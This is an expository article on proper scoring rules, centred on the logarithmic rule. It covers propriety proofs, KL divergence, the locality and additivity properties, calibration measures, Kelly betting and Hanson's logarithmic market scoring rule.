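# Logarithmic scoring rules and honest probability reports: properties and uses in evaluating AI systems

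## What a scoring rule does

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It takes the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. The logarithmic scoring rule, one of the oldest, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Scoring rules began in meteorology, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace their spread to economics, where researchers use them to elicit people's beliefs, and to statistics and machine learning, where researchers use them to fit models to data. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish between using a rule to encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest and using it to rank competing forecasters once the outcomes are known.

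### One event and one forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain tomorrow is $q$ and announces a probability $p$, which may differ from $q$. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A scoring rule for a yes-or-no event like this is a pair of functions, $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$, where $S(p,1)$ is the score if it rains and $S(p,0)$ is the score if it does not. Here a higher score is better.

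Today the forecaster cannot know which of the two scores will apply. What she can work out is the expected score, the average of the two weighted by her own belief:

$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

With more than two possible outcomes, the sum has one term for each outcome, weighted by the probability she believes it has.

The weights in this average are the forecaster's beliefs. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, warn against calling $q$ the true probability of the event, because another forecaster may hold a different $q$ for the same day. The theory also assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximise the expected score. Bickel, in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, makes that assumption about students who answer exam questions with probabilities. He grants that students have other aims, such as learning the material,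 but thinks it reasonable to suppose that they maximise their points, particularly where the programme divides its letter grades finely.

### Why the obvious rule fails

Most people would first think of a linear rule, which pays the forecaster the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she gives rain a probability of $p$, she gets $p$ if it rains and $1-p$ if it does not. This looks fair because she gets more when she gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

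Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, and her score is the probability she reported for the outcome that occurs. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 1, it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, so she can expect a higher score by claiming to be certain when she isn't.

The trouble is general. Under the linear rule the expected score works out to

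$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\,p$$

which is a straight line in $p$. For any belief above one half the line rises all the way to $p = 1$, and for any belief below one half it falls from its highest point at $p = 0$. At exactly one half it is flat, and every statement earns the same. A straight line has no peak in the middle, so the rule gives a forecaster who believes 0.7 no reason to stop at 0.7. Jolliffe and Stephenson reach the same result from the other side, with a penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome: it always pays to hedge to 0 or 1. (Hedging in this literature means announcing any probability other than the one you believe. Moving from 0.7 up to 1 therefore counts as hedging, although in ordinary English it would be the reverse.)

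In Bickel's exam setting, a student assigns probabilities to several possible answers. Under a linear rule, her best response is to put 1.0 on a single answer, so the teacher learns which answer she favors but not how sure she is, as on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

The linear rule has the same problem with forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. The forecaster reports a density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range, and the score is the curve's height at the value that occurs. Gneiting and Raftery consider a forecaster whose belief is the standard bell curve, centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. An honest report has an expected score of about 0.28. By their formula, a report that spreads all the probability evenly between −0.8 and 0.8 has a higher expected score, about 0.36, even though the forecaster believes there is roughly a 42% chance that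 the value will fall outside that range.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is proper if stating your true belief maximises your expected score, whatever that belief is. It is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. In symbols, a proper rule satisfies

$$q\,S(q,1) + (1-q)\,S(q,0) \;\ge\; q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

for every belief $q$ and every statement $p$, and a strictly proper rule reaches equality only at $p = q$.

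The zero-one rule illustrates the difference between the two definitions because it is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a score of 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. Its average over many cases is accuracy, the share of correct calls. A forecaster who believes an outcome has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 1. No report has a higher expected score than her honest one, but any other report above one half does equally well, so a reader can learn from her report only which outcome she thinks is more likely.

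Three strictly proper rules come up most often. In the last column's formulas, the forecaster gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that sum to 1, outcome $i$ occurs, and $o_j$ is 1 if $j = i$ and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | The event happens | It does not happen | Many outcomes, $i$ occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $\ln p$ | $\ln(1-p)$ | $\ln p_i$ |
| Brier (a penalty) | $(1-p)^2$ | $p^2$ | $\sum_j (o_j - p_j)^2$ |
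| Spherical | $\dfrac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$ | $\dfrac{1-p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$ | $\dfrac{p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$ |

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. It is 0 if that probability was 1, negative if it was lower, and minus infinity if it was 0. Reversing its sign gives log loss, which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy when they average it over many cases.

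The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better and its negative can serve as a reward. The usual yes-or-no version runs from 0 to 1, while the many-outcome formula, applied to rain and no rain, runs from 0 to 2 because it counts the same error once for each category. Both give the same incentives because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which report is best.

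The spherical rule, which came from psychology, treats a forecast's probabilities as a vector. The score is the probability of the actual outcome divided by the vector's length. Dividing by the length places every forecast on a sphere of radius 1, hence the name.

Sign conventions for scores vary between papers, which is a persistent nuisance. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, but most recent work treats them as penalties, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel also use penalties, though they acknowledge that such rules should really be called loss functions.

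The table below gives the expected scores for the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7. The Brier score is negated so that higher is better in every column.

| She says | Linear | Logarithmic | Brier, negated | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.61 | −0.21 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.76 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | −0.30 | 0.70 |

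Each rule has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column. The linear score rises all the way to the bottom row, while the other scores all peak when the stated probability is 0.7. Testing four statements against one belief does not prove that a rule is proper, but the proof for the logarithmic rule takes only a few lines.

### Honesty, calibration and discrimination

Propriety concerns honesty, which is whether a forecaster reports what she believes. Honesty is different from calibration, which is whether her reported probabilities match how often the events happen. In an example from the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a calibrated forecaster sees snow on 90% of the days for which she announced a 90% chance.

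Honesty and calibration can occur separately. A forecaster who sincerely feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time is honest but badly calibrated. A forecaster who has good evidence about each day's weather but always reports the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, but she isn't reporting what she believes.

A proper rule encourages honesty because a forecaster expects her best score from reporting what she believes, but it does not make those beliefs accurate. The same notes describe two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict a long series of independent events that all have the same probability. Alice believes the correct figure and Babur a wrong one. Both report honestly under the same proper rule, and in the long run Alice gets the better score.

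Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* covers it under its own heading, apart from reliability, which is the meteorologists' word for calibration. An example in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) shows why. Brier took ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have given no idea which occasions would be wet. On Brier's scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better, that constant forecast scores 0.42, while the real forecasts scored 0.19. Brier concluded that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies cannot by itself show how useful forecasts are, because it also matters how often the forecaster gives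 probabilities near 0 or 1.

AI researchers usually put numbers on calibration and discrimination with two measures, ECE and AUROC.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. To compute it, one groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 ten times and is right seven times, a gap of 0.2, and says 0.6 thirty times and is right eighteen times, a gap of zero. Her ECE is (10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 0.05. An ECE of zero is perfect, though the result can depend on the boundaries between groups.

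The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose two events that happened had forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4, and two that did not had forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong), so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four forecasts would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order, but the halved forecasts would mean something quite different to anyone who acted on them.

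Brier's constant forecast of 0.3 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so neither measure can replace a proper score.

### Where the rules came from

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, devised the first of these rules to stop forecasters from being tempted into "playing the system". He had observed that it was often easier to analyse how a forecast would affect the verification score than to analyse the weather. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and Gneiting and Raftery trace to his paper the general idea of a score that an honest report maximises. The word "proper" came later, apparently from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Waghmare and Ziegel instead credit Brier with first looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy, the designer of the Lisp programming language, with first stating the condition clearly, in 1956.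 McCarthy (1981), a letter to Martin Shubik at Yale, recalls that he was working on how to buy advice and imagined paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The payment had to bring out the weatherman's actual beliefs and get him to carry out the experiments that his client would have thought worth their cost. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. Leonard Savage, in 1971, was interested in personal probability itself and wanted to draw out one individual's opinion as precisely as possible. According to Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, Savage's paper followed at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti and appeared in December 1971, the month after Savage's sudden death.

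## Why the logarithmic rule rewards the true probability

For a yes-or-no event the proof takes one derivative. A forecaster who believes the event has probability $q$ and announces $p$ has the expected logarithmic score

$$E(p) = q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Her belief $q$ is fixed and she chooses $p$. Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives

$$E'(p) = \frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

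The denominator is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the slope has the sign of $q-p$. The expected score rises until $p$ reaches $q$ and falls from there on. The second derivative,

$$E''(p) = -\frac{q}{p^2} - \frac{1-q}{(1-p)^2}$$

is negative everywhere, which confirms that $p = q$ is a maximum and that there is no other. Only the endpoints remain. If she thinks both outcomes are possible, announcing 0 or 1 carries some chance of a score of minus infinity, so the expected score is minus infinity too. If she is certain that the event will happen, her expected score is simply $\ln p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The rule is therefore strictly proper.

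The middle expression for the slope shows why the expected score peaks at the probability the forecaster believes. When she raises $p$ slightly, her score improves at the rate $1/p$ if the event happens and worsens at the rate $1/(1-p)$ if it does not. Suppose she believes 0.7 and is considering reporting 0.9. Raising her report further would add to her expected score at the rate 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, and subtract from it at the rate 0.3/0.1, which is 3, so she should lower her report. At 0.7 both rates equal 1. Under the linear rule the rates are 0.7 and 0.3 whatever she reports, so her expected score keeps rising until she reports 1.

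| She believes 0.7 and says | Expected score | Lost by not saying 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | −1.389 | 0.778 |

The last row comes from 0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01. The first term is only −0.007, so nearly all of the expected penalty comes from the 30% chance that the event does not happen.

Many penalties that look just as sensible fail this test. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) consider penalties equal to the distance between forecast and outcome raised to some power, and find that only the square, which is the Brier score, is proper. A forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by announcing 1 under the plain distance, as under the linear rule, and about 0.60 under the cube.

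### More than two outcomes

With outcomes $1, \dots, m$, beliefs $q_i$ and stated probabilities $p_i$, the expected score is $\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. The result we need is Gibbs' inequality:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln p_i \;\le\; \sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

with equality only when the two distributions are the same.

The proof uses the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. (The line $x-1$ touches the logarithm at 1 and lies above it everywhere else.) Put $x = p_i/q_i$, multiply by $q_i$, and add up over the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible:

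$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i \;\le\; 0$$

The last step holds because her beliefs over those outcomes sum to 1 and her stated probabilities for them sum to at most 1. Equality holds throughout only if $p_i = q_i$ for every outcome.

Calculus Subwiki's *Logarithmic scoring rule is proper* reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for finding a maximum or minimum under a constraint, which here is that the stated probabilities sum to 1. At the best report, the ratio $q_i/p_i$ must be the same for every outcome; otherwise the forecaster could gain by moving a little probability from an outcome with a low ratio to one with a high ratio. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the common ratio is 1 and $p_i = q_i$ for every outcome.

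### What a misreport costs

Subtracting the two sides of Gibbs' inequality gives the expected score that a forecaster loses by announcing $p$ while believing $q$, sometimes called her regret:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. The right-hand column of the table above lists its values for a belief of 0.7.

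The honest forecaster's own expected score, $\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$, is also a familiar quantity. It is minus the Shannon entropy $H(q)$, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. So the expected score splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = -H(q) - D(q\,\|\,p)$$

The forecaster's belief fixes the entropy, which is 0 if she is certain, 0.611 if she believes the probability is 0.7, and 0.693 for a fair coin. With $m$ equally likely outcomes, it is $\ln m$. Her report affects only the divergence, which is zero when she reports what she believes.

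Suppose a forecaster believes that the three runners in a race have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of winning. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is −0.898. If she exaggerates the favourite's chances and reports 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, her expected score is −1.003. The difference of 0.105 is the KL divergence between her beliefs and her exaggerated report.

Because of the entropy term, even a perfectly honest and well-informed forecaster scores badly when outcomes are hard to predict. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat competing forecasters' scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of situations.

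The divergence formula also gives the average loss from a mistaken belief. If the event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who sincerely believes and reports 90% loses an average of 0.154 per event compared with reporting 70%. She would lose the same amount if she knew the probability was 70% and reported 90% anyway.

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Reporting 0.9 when you believe 0.7 lowers your expected logarithmic score by 0.154, but reporting 0.7 when you believe 0.9 lowers it by 0.116. The Brier score has a symmetric regret, which for a yes-or-no event is $(q-p)^2$, or 0.04 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery attribute to Savage the result that, for two outcomes, the regret can be symmetric only if it is proportional to that squared difference.

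### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

One picture covers the logarithmic rule and every other proper rule for a yes-or-no event. Put the forecaster's belief $q$ on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and her expected score on the vertical axis. Now fix an announcement, say 0.9. The expected score from announcing 0.9 is

$$q\,S(0.9,1) + (1-q)\,S(0.9,0)$$

which is a straight line in $q$. Its height at the left edge is the score she gets if the event does not happen, and its height at the right edge is the score she gets if it does. Each announcement has its own line. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, describe a scoring rule as a menu of payoffs from which the forecaster chooses. Here the lines are the menu, and a forecaster with belief $q$ chooses whichever line is highest at $q$.

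At each belief $q$, the height of the highest line is $G(q)$, the best expected score available to someone with that belief. The curve $G$ is convex because the upper edge of a collection of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards. If the rule is proper, the line for announcement $q$ is a tangent, touching the curve at $q$ and lying on or below it everywhere else.

The construction also works in reverse. Start with any smooth convex curve $G$ and draw its tangent at $p$. Pay a forecaster who announces $p$ the tangent's height at the right edge if the event happens, and its height at the left edge if it does not:

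$$S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p)$$

A forecaster who believes $q$ and announces $p$ then has an expected score equal to the height of that tangent at $q$. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so she can do no better than $G(q)$, and she gets $G(q)$ by announcing $q$. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. (If the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing it can serve as the tangent.) Her regret is the vertical gap between curve and tangent:

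$$G(q) - G(p) - (q-p)\,G'(p)$$

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. *Proper Scoring Rules* points out that McCarthy arrived at it about ten years before Bregman introduced it in 1967.

McCarthy's 1956 theorem and Savage's 1971 theorem covered a finite number of outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result to density forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery proved a simpler and more general version, for outcomes of almost any kind. They require expected scores to be finite, but allow a dishonest report to have an expected score of minus infinity, because otherwise the theorem would exclude the logarithmic rule.

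To recover the logarithmic and Brier rules, we need only the right curve for each.

| | Logarithmic | Brier, negated |
|---|---|---|
| Curve $G(p)$ | $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | $-p(1-p)$ |
| Slope $G'(p)$ | $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$ | $2p - 1$ |
| Tangent at the right edge, $S(p,1)$ | $\ln p$ | $-(1-p)^2$ |
| Tangent at the left edge, $S(p,0)$ | $\ln(1-p)$ | $-p^2$ |
| Gap at $q$ | KL divergence | $(q-p)^2$ |

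For the logarithmic rule, when we add $(1-p)$ times the slope to the curve, the two $\ln(1-p)$ terms cancel, leaving $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln p = \ln p$.

Both curves start at 0 on the left, dip in the middle and return to 0 on the right. The Brier curve is a shallow parabola with its lowest point at −0.25, and its slope stays between −1 and 1. The logarithmic curve dips to −0.693 and becomes vertical at the two edges. At 0.7 its value is −0.611 and its slope is 0.847. The tangent there meets the right edge at −0.357, which is ln 0.7, and the left edge at −1.204, which is ln 0.3. The tangent at 0.99 is much steeper and meets the left edge at −4.605. As the point of contact approaches 1, the left end of the tangent drops without limit, so the logarithmic rule's penalty for being certain and wrong is unbounded.

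The picture also shows why the linear rule fails to reward honesty. The upper edge of its lines is a V with height $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. At a belief of 0.7, the line for announcing 0.7 lies below this edge, so another announcement has a higher expected score. Accuracy has the same V, but all announcements above one half share its right arm, so an honest report does as well as any other on the same side of one half.

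With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a convex surface and the tangent lines become tangent planes. Writing $G_i'$ for the slope of the surface in the direction of outcome $i$, the score is

$$S(p,i) = G(p) + G_i'(p) - \sum_j p_j\,G_j'(p)$$

Gneiting and Raftery obtain the logarithmic score $\ln p_i$ from $G(p) = \sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, and the negated Brier score from $G(p) = \sum_j p_j^2 - 1$. $G$ need not be symmetric in the outcomes, so the same construction can be used to design rules that score some outcomes differently from others.

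### Where each rule puts its weight

All strictly proper rules have their peak in the same place but differ in how steeply the expected score falls away from it. For any smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected score is

$$E'(p) = (q-p)\,w(p)$$

where the weight $w(p)$ is the second derivative of $G$, or how sharply the curve bends at $p$. For the logarithmic rule the weight is $1/(p(1-p))$, as the derivative at the start of this section already showed. For the Brier score it is 2 at every probability.

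Buja and colleagues use the weight to approximate the regret from a small error as $\tfrac12 w(q)(p-q)^2$. Under the logarithmic rule, the weight is 4 at a probability of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. A sufficiently small error therefore produces about 25 times as much regret near 0.99 as near 0.5, whereas under the Brier score it produces the same regret at both.

The weights also have a practical meaning, which depends on how people use forecasts. Suppose a road crew must decide whether to grit a road against ice. Gritting a road that stays dry costs $c$, leaving an icy road untreated costs $1-c$, and the right decision costs nothing. If the probability of ice is $q$, gritting has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and not gritting has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. Gritting is the better choice when $q$ is above $c$, so $c$ is the crew's threshold for action.

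Suppose the forecaster believes 0.7 but announces 0.9. A crew with a threshold of 0.3 grits the road either way, so the exaggeration doesn't harm it. A crew with a threshold of 0.8 grits when it should have stayed at home, which raises its expected cost, given the forecaster's belief, from 0.14 to 0.24. In general, a misreport harms only the crews whose thresholds lie between $p$ and $q$, and it raises each crew's expected cost by the distance between $q$ and that crew's threshold.

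The forecaster's regret equals the sum of these losses over crews with every possible threshold, with the loss at threshold $c$ weighted by $w(c)$. Under the Brier score, which gives every threshold a weight of 2, announcing 0.9 instead of 0.7 produces a regret of 0.04. Under the logarithmic score, the regret is 0.154, as in the first table.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) presents a method that covers both proper scoring rules and simple two-choice decisions like the crew's. Building on Schervish's theorem, Buja and colleagues interpret a proper rule as a mixture of such decisions, with the weight function setting the proportions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which belong to people for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, and so it penalises confident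 mistakes heavily. Accuracy puts all its weight on a threshold of one half.

Buja and colleagues place these rules in one family, with weights proportional to $(p(1-p))^{a-1}$. Setting $a = 0$ gives the logarithmic rule, $a = 1$ gives the Brier score, and as $a$ grows the rule approaches accuracy. They find that $a = -\tfrac12$ gives a rule implicit in boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. That rule puts even more weight on extreme probabilities than the logarithmic rule does. They also suggest that, when the threshold that matters is known, the weight function should peak there.

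Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and applications of proper scoring rules*, note that every statistical decision problem gives rise to a proper scoring rule. The rule scores a forecast by the result of taking the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. A forecaster scored this way has no reason to misreport, because a false report cannot lead to an action she expects to turn out better than the one her honest report would lead to.

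### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. If the score is money, she is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payout. Chambers and colleagues confirm that a risk-neutral person always reports her true belief, then study risk-averse people, who may do better by reporting something else. The proof also assumes that the forecaster has a single probability $q$ in mind. Some people don't, and economists often model them as holding a set of probabilities and judging each option by the probability that makes it worst.

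We differentiated with respect to $p$ while holding $q$ fixed, which is valid only if announcing $p$ cannot affect whether the event happens. If it could, $q$ would depend on $p$ and the derivative would have an extra term.

Finally, whoever pays the score must record the outcome correctly. The $q$ in the expected score is the forecaster's probability of being paid $S(p,1)$. If the records contain errors, she does best to announce her probability that the event will be recorded, whether or not it happens.

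## What sets the logarithmic rule apart from other proper rules

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Statisticians call such a rule local. If a forecaster gives three runners probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first runner wins, she scores ln 0.6, however she divided the other 0.4 between the losers. Under the Brier and spherical rules, that division changes her score. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

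### The locality theorem

Suppose the score is $f(p_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs, where $f$ is a smooth function. A forecaster with beliefs $q_1, \dots, q_m$ has the expected score $\sum_i q_i f(p_i)$. If she moves a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome 2 to outcome 1, her expected score changes by about

$$\varepsilon\,\big[\,q_1 f'(p_1) - q_2 f'(p_2)\,\big]$$

If the rule is proper, no such move can help her when she is reporting honestly, whichever direction the probability moves. The bracket must therefore be zero at $p = q$:

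$$q_1 f'(q_1) = q_2 f'(q_2)$$

This has to hold for every set of beliefs. With three outcomes, $q_1$ and $q_2$ can be any two positive numbers that sum to less than 1, because the third outcome takes up the remainder. So $x f'(x)$ has the same value at any two points whose sum is below 1. The points 0.7 and 0.8 sum to more than 1, but each of them can be paired with 0.1, so they agree as well. It follows that $x f'(x)$ is a constant, $b$, over the whole range, and

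$$f'(x) = \frac{b}{x}, \qquad f(x) = a + b\ln x$$

The constant $b$ must be positive, since otherwise honesty would not give the highest expected score.

With two outcomes the argument breaks down, because $q_2$ is always $1 - q_1$. The condition compares each $x$ only with $1-x$:

$$x f'(x) = (1-x) f'(1-x)$$

Many functions satisfy this equation. For example, the negated Brier score, $f(x) = -(1-x)^2$, makes both sides equal to $2x(1-x)$. Every rule is local for a yes-or-no question, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer the logarithmic rule for such a question.

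Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved the theorem in 1966 for differentiable scores. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry's *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (2012) cites Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) for a version that also lets the rule add a different fixed amount for each outcome. Instead of differentiability, McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) assumes only that the score always improves as the probability reported for the actual outcome rises, and proves that a strictly proper local rule must then be differentiable. That proof also needs at least three outcomes. For two, McCutcheon gives a strictly proper rule whose score jumps at probabilities of one third and two thirds.

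For forecasts of a continuous quantity, *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) describes a wider family of proper rules, including one due to Hyvärinen. These rules use both the height and the derivatives of the forecast density at the observed value.

### Scores that add up

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a sequence of outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

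$$\ln P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a forecaster gives rain on Monday a probability of 0.6. It rains, and she then gives rain on Tuesday a probability of 0.5. It rains again. Her two scores are −0.511 and −0.693, which sum to −1.204. If she had instead forecast both days together on Sunday, with the same beliefs, she would have given two wet days a probability of 0.3, and ln 0.3 is also −1.204. (The training loss of a language model is a sum of this kind, with one term for each piece of text.)

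The Brier score does not add up in this way. In an example from McCutcheon, two forecasters, here called Ann and Ben, predict rain in New York and Tokyo, and both treat rain in the two cities as independent. Ann gives each city a probability of 1/2. Ben gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. It rains in both. The table compares the sum of the two cities' scores with the score of a single forecast over the four possible combinations of rain and no rain.

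| | Logarithmic, city by city | Logarithmic, joint | Brier penalty, city by city | Brier penalty, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Ben | −1.322 | −1.322 | 0.484 | 0.844 |

Ben has the better logarithmic score whether the cities are scored separately or jointly. Under the Brier score, he wins when they are scored separately but loses on the joint forecast. The Brier score also depends on the order of the questions. If Ben first forecasts whether the two cities will have the same weather, and then forecasts New York once he knows the answer, his total penalty is 0.471 instead of 0.484. Each of these methods rewards honesty, but the contest organizer's choice among them can decide the winner.

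When a forecast covers a very large number of possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule may be the only practical one. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and $2^{63}$ possible sets of results, about nine quintillion. The logarithmic score of a forecast for the whole tournament depends only on the probabilities the forecaster gave for the 63 matches that took place, while the Brier score depends on the probability of every possible set of results.

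### The growth of a bettor's wealth

Additivity also connects the logarithmic score to gambling. Suppose a bettor divides all her money among the possible outcomes of an event, placing a fraction $p_i$ on outcome $i$. A bookmaker pays $1/m_i$ for each unit staked on the outcome that occurs, where the $m_i$ are the bookmaker's own probabilities and sum to 1. If outcome $i$ occurs, her wealth is multiplied by $p_i/m_i$, and the logarithm of her wealth rises by

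$$\ln p_i - \ln m_i$$

This is her logarithmic score minus the bookmaker's. Over a series of bets, the multipliers multiply and their logarithms add, so the total difference between the two scores gives the growth of her wealth. A bettor who wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore stake her money in proportion to the probabilities she believes. Gamblers call this the Kelly strategy, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

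If the true probabilities are $q$, her expected growth per bet is the difference between two KL divergences:

$$D(q\,\|\,m) - D(q\,\|\,p)$$

A bettor who divides all her money between the outcomes according to her probabilities makes money in the long run only if those probabilities are closer to the truth, measured by KL divergence, than the bookmaker's. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the bookmaker prices it at 0.5. If she stakes 70% of her money on the event and 30% against it, the natural logarithm of her money grows by an average of 0.082 per bet. After 100 bets with 70 wins, she has about 3,700 times her starting money. If she instead stakes 90% on the event and 10% against it, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.071 per bet. After the same 100 results, she has less than a thousandth of her starting money, even though she was right that the bookmaker's price was too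 low.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

A scoring rule elicits one person's forecast. To combine the knowledge of many people, the economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets them share one. The market always displays a current forecast, and anyone may replace it. A trader who does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. If she changes the probability of outcome $i$ from $m_i$ to $p_i$ and that outcome occurs, she earns

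$$b\ln p_i - b\ln m_i$$

where $b$ is a positive constant that sets the stakes. She can always earn zero by leaving the forecast alone, and she expects to profit by changing it to what she believes.

In the sum of payments to successive traders, every forecast cancels except the first and the last, so the sponsor pays the same total whether one person moves the forecast or a thousand people do. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) notes that the sponsor loses at most $b\ln n$ with $n$ initially equally likely outcomes. The post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets $b$ as the price the sponsor pays for information. A trader who believes $q$ and finds the market at $m$ expects to earn $b\,D(q\,\|\,m)$ by moving it to $q$.

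In practice traders usually buy and sell shares, where a share in outcome $j$ pays 1 if $j$ occurs. If traders hold $x_j$ shares in each outcome, the market maker uses the cost function

$$C(x) = b\ln\sum_j e^{x_j/b}$$

which *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) derives from the scoring rule. A purchase costs the increase in $C$, and the current price of a share is the market's probability for that outcome:

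$$m_i = \frac{e^{x_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/b}}$$

Suppose $b$ is 100 and a yes-or-no market stands at 0.5. A trader who believes 0.7 buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.7, which takes 84.7 shares and costs 51.1. Her net gain is 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 33.6 if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.3/0.5) = −51.1 if it does not. The sponsor can lose at most 69.3.

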